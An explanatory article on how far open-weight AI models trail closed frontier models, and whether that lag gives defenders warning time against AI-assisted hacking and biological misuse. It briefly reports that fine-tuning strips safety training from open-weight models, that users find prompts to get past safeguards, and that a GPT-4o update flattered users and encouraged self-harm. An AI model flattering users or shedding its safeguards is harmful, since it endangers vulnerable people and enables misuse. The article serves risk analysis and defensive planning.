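# The lag between closed frontier models and open-weight models as warning time

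## What open weights are and why the lag could serve as a warning

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through an interface such as a chat website. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. In recent years, closed models have set the frontier, and open-weight models have matched it after a delay of some months, called the lag.

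Several researchers and one government institute have suggested treating the lag as advance notice. They say that what the best closed models can do today is a fair guide to what anyone with suitable hardware will soon be able to do unsupervised, so those who would have to defend against misuse can start early. The discussion centres on hacking and biological weapons. It is somewhat urgent because developers cannot take back weights once they are public.

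### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture are enough to run it, and the weights are easy to copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a file size of 60.8 GiB for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters. That model fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with 16 GB of memory.

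*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems a company keeps for internal use, through hosted access, to the release of weights, data and code together. Publication of the weights is the step that matters for misuse. Citing Kapoor and colleagues (2024), the paper lists what changes at that point: access is broader, users can customise the model more and run it locally, and the developer cannot rescind access or monitor use.

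Broad access and local use are also why people want open weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The benefits it lists include private hosting, with no data going back to a provider, and a stable base that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights.

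Releasing a model's weights weakens the safeguards that limit misuse. Most safeguards, including identity checks, usage monitoring, account bans and the filters that screen prompts and answers, work only while requests pass through the developer's systems. The filters are extra processes in the code that runs the model, so anyone with the weights, the architecture and some technical background can write other code that leaves them out, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains. Trained refusals are in the weights and so travel with the download, but further training (fine-tuning) can remove them. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think practical protections can at best make harmful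 fine-tuning onerous. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks is harder than removing a filter, and takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise.

A developer that releases open weights also loses the chance to withdraw a flawed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month and that OpenAI had no way to recall. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem at release. Before releasing the model, it had fine-tuned versions for biological and cyber misuse to see how far an attacker could get, and its safety advisory group concluded that even those versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability.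 Such tests have to come before release, because the developer can't take the weights back if a later test goes badly.

Deleting an open-weight model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. One copy is still available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page listed 9,808 downloads in a month. WizardLM 2 is weak by 2026 standards, but a dangerous model would spread in the same way.

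### The argument and where it comes from

The case for the lag as a warning has four steps:

1. A developer trains a closed model that can do something dangerous which earlier models could not, and testing or early use brings this to light.
2. The developer tells others, whether the public, a government or the organisations most exposed.
3. These defenders prepare. They repair software, say, or screen orders for hazardous materials, and they may be able to use the closed model for part of the work.
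4. Some months later an open-weight model reaches the same level, and people who intend harm can use the capability without safeguards.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) gave an early version of this argument, with a reason to expect its last step, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, a fixed training budget buys more performance each year as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first, but the price of any given level of performance falls, so smaller developers reach it too. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Publishing weights spares everyone else even the reduced cost of training, so Pilz and colleagues describe it as immediate and irreversible diffusion.

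They call the time available for building defences the critical period. In their discussion, it begins when a developer discovers the dangerous capability, but in their conclusion it begins when the developer discloses the capability. Only the developer can prepare between discovery and disclosure, so counting from discovery overstates the time everyone else has.

In 2024 a report by the research organisation Epoch AI, quoted in TIME, described the lag between closed and open models as a window in which policymakers and AI companies could assess frontier capabilities before open models had them. A more ambitious idea is that society could use the window to defend itself. This has become known as the adaptation buffer, a term from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

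Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building technical safeguards to keep malicious actors from getting AI they could use to cause a catastrophe. She accepts most of their starting points, including that AI may make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that present defences would not reliably stop them. But she objects to making indefinite restriction the goal.

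Toner's argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever system is currently most advanced, which needs a computing cluster large enough for a government to monitor. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, and the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability falls quickly. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Controls would become more invasive and less effective, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces of uranium in the soil.

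Policymakers can still use the time before a capability spreads. Toner suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening DNA synthesis orders and stockpiling protective equipment, though she offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity. She sees two ways to gain more time. One is to delay wide availability somewhat, as developers already do when they keep frontier models private. The other is to forecast specific capabilities earlier. She does not promise that any of this will be enough if AI advances very fast, and her argument covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

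*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what "adapting" would involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability while holding fixed how far it has spread. In its framework, a capability is developed, spreads and is used, which leads to an initial harm and then to that harm's wider impact. Adaptation acts on the later links in this chain. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses a model to write personalised fraudulent emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. The company can respond with what the paper calls avoidance (making its employees' contact details harder to find), defence (training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files) and remedy (planting misleading documents on its servers so that a successful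 theft does less damage).

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, does the same for possible responses, then puts some of them in place and measures the effect. Early information gives everyone more time for each stage. They recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. They also suggest using the frontier's lead over widely available systems for defense, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

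AISI calls this interval "preparation time" but uses the term more narrowly, for the time that cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems have before today's frontier hacking capabilities might become available without the same safeguards. A hospital without that access may get the warning on the same day but be able to do much less about it.

That worry is central to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), which applies the idea to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic gave to a small group of organisations in April 2026. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that restricted access provides time but no plan for using it. They compare it to China's zero-Covid policy, which held the virus off for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because vaccines were less potent and too few of the vulnerable elderly had taken them. They also list drawbacks of a buffer: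 useful products arrive later, outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about its model, and only some organisations have access. A more basic objection is that restriction now gains only months, if that. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) says the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies believe that nobody can confine these capabilities to benign actors any longer.

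### What the argument needs

The lag can serve as a warning only if somebody notices the capability while it exists only in closed models. Pilz and colleagues point out that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is broadly available. Toner raises the possibility that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case, there may be no earlier closed model to learn from.

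The developer then has to disclose what it found to people who can use the information. Bernardi and colleagues recount that in 2024 companies were releasing frontier models before any public body had tested them, reportedly in part because it was difficult to coordinate with institutes in several countries.

Defenders also have to act, and knowing about a danger doesn't reliably lead people to do so. Society took decades to respond to the evidence on smoking, for example. Software repairs are quicker, but a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. Extra months also help only where a workable defence exists, and there may be little defenders can do against some capabilities. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one protein model, for which even a better model may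 not easily find a cure.

Finally, the lag has to be long enough for defenders to prepare, and the closed model has to stay reasonably well guarded in the meantime. Users find prompts that get past safeguards, and weights can leak. Meta's Llama weights were online a week after the company began offering them to researchers on request. If attackers can already get what they want from the closed model, the date of the open-weight release is of little use to defenders.

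### Lag, score gap and warning time

The lag is the time, in months, between the first closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. It is easy to confuse with the score gap, which is the difference, in points, between the scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed closed models in both score and time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi scored 337 on a general index of AI progress, 31 points below the closed Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Raschka measures the lag from the day a public closed model first matched or beat Kimi's score to the day Kimi's weights came out, November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to do so, 64 days before Kimi's release. He also gives a figure of 93 days, which runs to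 the date of his comparison, 29 days after the release.

Benchmark points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average, and by 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It likens those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A defender planning repairs needs the lag in months. Current estimates range from Raschka's two months to the six or seven that Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds for hacking skills.

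Even the right lag overstates the time available, because defenders rarely start on the first day. What they have is the warning time:

warning time = lag − delay before defenders know of the capability and can act on it

Suppose the lag is six months. If the developer discloses the capability after two months and defenders need another month to get access to the closed model, they have three months left to make repairs. Repairs that take four months would be finished a month after the open-weight model's release. If the lag shrank to four months and the delays stayed the same, defenders would have only one month left, so cutting the lag by a third would cut the warning time by two thirds. Disclosing the capability a month sooner would give defenders as much extra time as delaying the open-weight release by a month.

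Defenders who act on a good forecast can begin before any closed model has the capability, which gives them more warning time than the lag alone. When Toner wrote, she believed such a forecast already existed for models able to help novices create known pathogens. Defenders can also begin before the measured lag does if a developer finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model and tells them at once. Raschka's dates cover only public releases, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

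## The lag measured on general benchmarks

Most published lags come from the same subtraction, which starts from an open-weight model's score on some benchmark:

lag = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

### One release worked through

Raschka gives a 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, based on scores from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lag runs from September 1, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, to November 4, when Kimi's weights came out.

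His other figure, 93 days, is higher because Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, the day of his comparison. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then drops to the new model's lag at release. An average over all the days in a period therefore tends to be higher than an average over releases. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for warning time, because anyone could download the model after November 4, so the extra 29 days gave defenders no additional warning.

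The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights for July 27. Until then, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) points out, developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Raschka counts to the day of the weights and gets 95 days. Counting to the launch would give 84 days, but Moonshot still controlled all access between the two dates.

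A single release can reach several levels at once, and each level has its own lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched both the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-4o, from May 13, 2024. TIME measures from GPT-4 and reports a lag of about 16 months, while Raschka measures from GPT-4o and reports 71 days. Both figures are correct, but Raschka's rule always uses the highest level the new model reaches, which gives the shortest lag.

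A defender may care about a lower level of capability. Suppose someone had found a dangerous ability in Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, so an open-weight model had reached that level by November 4 at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5's release. This upper limit is more than twice the headline lag of 64 days.

Raschka also follows the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, which scores 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. That lag is informative about how American open-weight developers are doing but not about warning time, because the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been in circulation for four weeks.

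### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The accuracy of these dates depends on the scale used to compare models. A single benchmark is useful for at most a year or two, because the top models soon get nearly everything right and their scores differ little. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No model has been tested on all of them, so a plain average would favour models that weren't tested on the hard ones.

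Epoch AI gets around this with item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so the formula predicts 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

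The software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. If models that do well elsewhere fail a particular benchmark, its estimated difficulty goes up, and a good result on it then counts for more. A model needs at least four scores that are neither close to zero nor close to perfect. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. The technical background is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers helped write.

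Equal distances on the scale are meant to be equally impressive, so going from 140 to 150 should be as big a step as going from 100 to 110. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

The scores are estimates, with 90% intervals about 4 to 6 points wide for the strongest models of mid-2026. They also change when new results are added, even for models whose own results have not changed. The closed GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in the data Epoch AI used in May 2026, and 10.7 points ahead in Epoch AI's September data.

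### Three estimates from Epoch AI

The organisation's first widely reported figure predates the ECI and is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Ben Cottier, the lead researcher on the organisation's report, told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was much shorter, at an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch rounded this to three months in its headline. It plotted the best closed and best open-weight ECI scores against date and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. The vertical distance averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch counted an open-weight model as level if the difference in scores could be noise. For instance, DeepSeek-V2 counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, though it scored 125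 to GPT-4's 126.

The gap varied widely around the average. For some weeks in the summer of 2024 there was no gap, because Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-mini reopened the gap in September.

Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 figures of four months and 8 points (interval 7 to 11). For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the ECI each time, and counted the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns.

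That test is generous, since an open-weight model can score lower in 94 of 100 reruns and still count as having caught up. Epoch AI says the lag would be six months instead of four if the open-weight model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's.

Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the end of that period, illustrates the difference. On the September scores, the first closed model to score above it was Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, so by the stricter rule Kimi was 191 days behind on May 28. But the two models' intervals overlap. If they are treated as tied, the lag is counted from December 11, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead, and falls to 168 days.

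Epoch AI describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the one it found in 2025. These two numbers are weak evidence of a trend. One is an average over almost three years and the other over five months, the methods differ, and the 2026 estimate of four months is well inside the 2025 interval.

It also gives two reasons to think the real lag is longer than four months. Closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, where *How far behind are open models?* finds them 8 to 10 months behind.

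### Why 8 points are not four months

Since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out in September 2024, the measured lag has been four months. Converting the score gap into time gives a longer lag. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 ECI points a year over the same period, and at that pace 8 points take 8/14 of a year, or almost seven months.

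Much of the difference comes from the 5% rule, which lets an open-weight model count as level with closed models that score somewhat higher. This shortens the lag but doesn't affect the score gap, which is a plain subtraction. Without the rule, the lag is six months, much closer to seven.

The frontier also moves unevenly, so the long-run average can be badly wrong for a particular period. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the best score rose by only 3.2 points in almost six months. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, it rose by 11.4 points in six and a half months. An 8-point gap would take about 14 months to cover at the slower rate and about four and a half months at the faster rate.

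The lag in months can shrink while the gap in scores stays the same or widens, because closed models have been improving quickly. When the lag shrinks and the score gap widens, open-weight models are further behind in capability, but defenders have less time before those models reach any given level.

### Estimates from other scales

Artificial Analysis publishes two general indexes that have been used to estimate the lag. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on hard tests, which the company replaces from time to time. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index uses item response theory, as the ECI does. The company designed it to compare models released years apart, which is why Raschka chose it.

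yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, charted the lag on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. Out of 324 open-weight models, the chart keeps the 23 that beat every open-weight model before them. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which scored about the same as Claude 3 Opus. By mid-2026 it was between 2 and 3.5 months: DeepSeek V4 Pro came 2.2 months after Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.2 came 3.4 months after GPT-5.4.

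The older part of this chart is less reliable. Version 4.1 of the index uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, so models from 2023 score near the bottom and their order is partly noise. yaroslavvb removed one early model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above models that were clearly stronger when it came out.

*How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart with ECI scores in June 2026 and got a noticeably different result. The table below compares the lags, in months, at the release of the weights. The Progress Index lags are Raschka's, and the Intelligence Index lags are yaroslavvb's. The ECI lags come from applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

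| Open-weight model | Weights released | Progress Index | Intelligence Index v4.1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2.3 | – | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | – | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | – | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | – | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | – | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 | – | 4.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 | – | – |
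| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | – | – | – |

The Progress Index figure for Amazon Ergo, missing from its row, is 5.7 months, or Raschka's 175 days.

DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight reasoning model to get close to OpenAI's, and whether it was one month behind or four depends on which OpenAI model it is compared with. Raschka counts 130 days from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. On the ECI, R1 scores 139.7, higher than both. The first closed model to score above R1 was the full version of o1, at 142.7, released 34 days before R1.

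On the Intelligence Index, the lag fell sharply between DeepSeek V3 and the 2026 models. On the ECI, however, all three 2026 models in the table have longer lags than the three from 2024 and early 2025. Six releases are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show that any claim of steady convergence depends on the choice of index. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated the Intelligence Index trend to a lag of zero around December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on the Progress Index.

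Tiny differences in score can also change the measured lag a lot, because the closed frontier rises in steps. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.97 on the ECI and GPT-4o scores 128.80. Because Llama is just ahead, it is compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, which gives a lag of 33 days. If Llama had scored a fifth of a point lower, the lag would have been 71 days, and the 90% interval for its score is about 6 points wide.

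One way to deal with the steps is to fit smooth lines to the closed and open-weight scores and measure the distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and reflects the longer trend. However, a smooth line can hide a sudden change, such as one unusually strong release.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) takes this approach with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about 12 hours. Mozilla's fit puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose horizons double every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models' horizons are about 1.74 times as long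 as those of open-weight models.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. Its result is close to Epoch AI's four months, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure rises to six months without the 5% rule. Mozilla's lag also shrinks over time, because open-weight models' horizons double every 3.9 months in the same fit, faster than those of closed models.

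### What general scores can tell defenders about danger

A general index is a reasonable first guide to when a capability will spread. Models that are better at one kind of difficult work are usually better at others, so a single number can summarise dozens of benchmarks. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, an open-weight model approaching its score should be tested for the same ability. On the evidence above, defenders should expect such an open-weight model within months.

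But the indexes mostly measure things other than dangerous capabilities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally. The tests include automating office software and answering questions about long PDF files, but none is dedicated to hacking or to help with biological weapons. Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which uses many hacking benchmarks that its general index leaves out.

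Lags for particular skills can be longer than the general one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that AISI puts the lag for hacking at four to seven months. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came close to the closed frontier on popular benchmarks but was far behind it in AISI's hacking tests. A defender who relied on its general scores would have overestimated how dangerous it was.

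A general index can also understate a model's capabilities, which is the more worrying error. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. An open-weight model built for biology could therefore be dangerous while scoring far below the top models on a general index, and a chart of the general lag would not show it.

Even a well-matched index would not give a precise date when open-weight models become dangerous. Suppose a closed model completes half of a set of harmful tasks, and the best open-weight model is 8 ECI points behind. The formula predicts that the open-weight model completes about 16% of the tasks if success rises with ECI score as steeply as it does on ARC-AGI, and about 35% if it rises as gradually as on WeirdML. In the second case, an attacker who can make repeated attempts may not need to wait for the open-weight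 model to catch up.

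## Why estimates of the lag disagree

Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Intelligence Index gives a lag of 2.2 months and the ECI gives 8.5 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model in five domains and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

Estimates also disagree about whether the lag has shrunk since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. It has shrunk on the Intelligence Index, and AISI found open-weight models catching up in hacking too, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that the time open-weight models need to catch up halves with each generation. But *How far behind are open models?*,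 a study of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026, finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Doubleword calculated the lag separately for each of 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks and found that the average hardly changed.

| Measure | Lag around DeepSeek-R1 (months) | Lag in 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 (DeepSeek V3) | 2.2–3.4 |
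| Tests chosen for each era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 | 4.8–6 |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | 4.3 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Average of 18 benchmarks (Doubleword) | just under 5 | just under 5 |
| ECI, at release | 1.1 | 4.7–8.5 |
| 17 benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | smallest in the series | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |

Much of the dispute is about the starting value. A series that puts DeepSeek almost ten months behind in the winter of 2024–25 can show the lag shrinking by many months afterward, while one that puts it a month behind can hardly show anything but an increase.

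### The study of 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. It then measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on January 20, 2025. This pair contributes one data point of 4.3 months for each benchmark where this happened, no matter how many of that benchmark's thresholds both models crossed.

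The study uses about 110 data points from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot download. The lag is roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on the private ones. In both groups, the lag reaches a low point around DeepSeek-R1 and then rises. The groups share no benchmarks, so this trend is less likely to result from the study's choice of tests. However, the data are uneven, because only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent tester that ran every model under comparable settings, and developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves.

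The study measures a backward-looking gap, which is how old a gap is on the day an open-weight model closes it. Defenders would rather know the forward-looking gap, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models, but that is a forecast. The backward-looking gap can be compared across dates because, at each date, the study leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model had yet crossed.

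The definition also explains some of the disagreement with Raschka, who compares each release only with the highest level it reaches. The 17-benchmark study also counts lower levels that no earlier open-weight model had reached. Kimi K2.5 therefore has a data point of about ten months in the study, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

### Two tests of unfamiliar tasks

The study's team also runs WeirdML, a private benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. An earlier analysis of WeirdML, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), covered 19 tasks and models going back to GPT-4. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. No open-weight model, including DeepSeek-R1 and its May 2025 update, had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models by about August 2025, 11 months after o1-preview. The analysis tentatively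 concluded that the lag was not shrinking.

How long open-weight models took to match o1-preview depends on the measure. They took 4.3 months on the Progress Index and more than 11 months on WeirdML. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, they took 8.5 months, because only the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored high enough.

The 17-benchmark study updates the WeirdML analysis and includes WeirdML among its private tests, so the two are not independent evidence. Epoch AI's furniture assembly test is more independent. Models have to spot assembly mistakes in 60 photos from three IKEA builds (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up*, 2026). The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, and Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind.

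The seven-month lag is imprecise. If each photo counts once, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. The frontier rose by about 5 points a month, so chance alone could easily move the measured lag by a month or more. Still, seven months is longer than most lags on general indexes, and probably few developers had much reason to train for this test.

### Training towards public tests

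Open-weight models look about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the models' developers train with the tests in mind, do not fully remove benchmark questions from the training data, or both.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says that Chinese developers want, for commercial reasons, to look as if they are always close behind the best closed models. They can do this without cheating, because leading American companies pay very large sums for training environments (practice tasks for a model), and the developers following them can buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Training on an environment that resembles a popular benchmark raises a model's score on it. Lambert still considers these models strong, and thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting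 alone.

Private benchmarks may favour closed models and so overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Testing closed models on two others, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, means sending the questions to the developers' servers, so the developers could have seen them.

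Training towards public tests makes the lag in general ability look shorter than it is. Defenders probably have more time than public benchmarks indicate before an open-weight model gains a skill that no popular test covers, but they should not count on extra time for skills that developers deliberately train models on.

### Benchmarks that belong to one era

Developers and testers change which skills they prioritize. Lambert estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months, and since ChatGPT it has moved from chat and simple mathematics to complex coding and office work.

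Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras and use different tests for each. In the early scaling era, when models were tested on tasks such as school mathematics problems and short programs, no open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

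Three eras are limited evidence for the claimed halving. Six months is well over half of 8.5, so the latest halving depends on starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored lower than GPT-5.2 on these tests. The result also depends on measuring how long open models took to catch up with the first closed model of each era. In the early scaling era, DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, the last closed model of that era, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release. That is shorter than the 8.5-month lag in the next era.

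The idea of a cycle is more convincing than the halving. A closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. A lag measured late in an era therefore underestimates the lag after the next advance. This is mildly encouraging for warning time, because a new kind of dangerous capability may well appear at the start of an era, when open-weight developers have the most to copy.

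The choice of tests also determines which skills an index measures. Doubleword found that the coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks rose moderately. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. That helps explain why the lag has shrunk so much on the index while the average lag across the separate benchmarks is flat.

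### Models that nobody tested

An estimate of the lag will be too short if testers leave out the first closed model to reach a given score, and too long if they leave out the first open-weight model to reach it.

The 17-benchmark study tried to correct for this. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge, for each threshold, whether some untested model would probably have crossed it first, and dropped the data point if the omission mattered. The study then overruled some of these judgements, always to keep a data point that Claude had rejected.

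Gaps in testing are probably more common for open-weight models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the study's data source had almost no Chinese open-weight models, so the study added five by hand from public or self-reported scores. A reader commented on the study that METR's latest test of a Chinese model dated from November 2025. Testing more closed models also gives them more chances of a lucky score, which can make the closed frontier appear to cross a threshold earlier than it did.

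These omissions tend to lengthen the lag, so defenders may have less time than the study suggests. They could also exaggerate the lag's recent rise, since the newest models are the most likely to lack scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2 at the time. One of the authors agreed, in a reply to the same reader, that a score of around 46% would produce data points showing lags of about five to nine months. The author had expected the model to reduce the lag more than it had so far.

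### Token budgets and scaffolding

A model's score depends on how much it may write while working on a problem (its token budget) and on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports separate results for different scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, using a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

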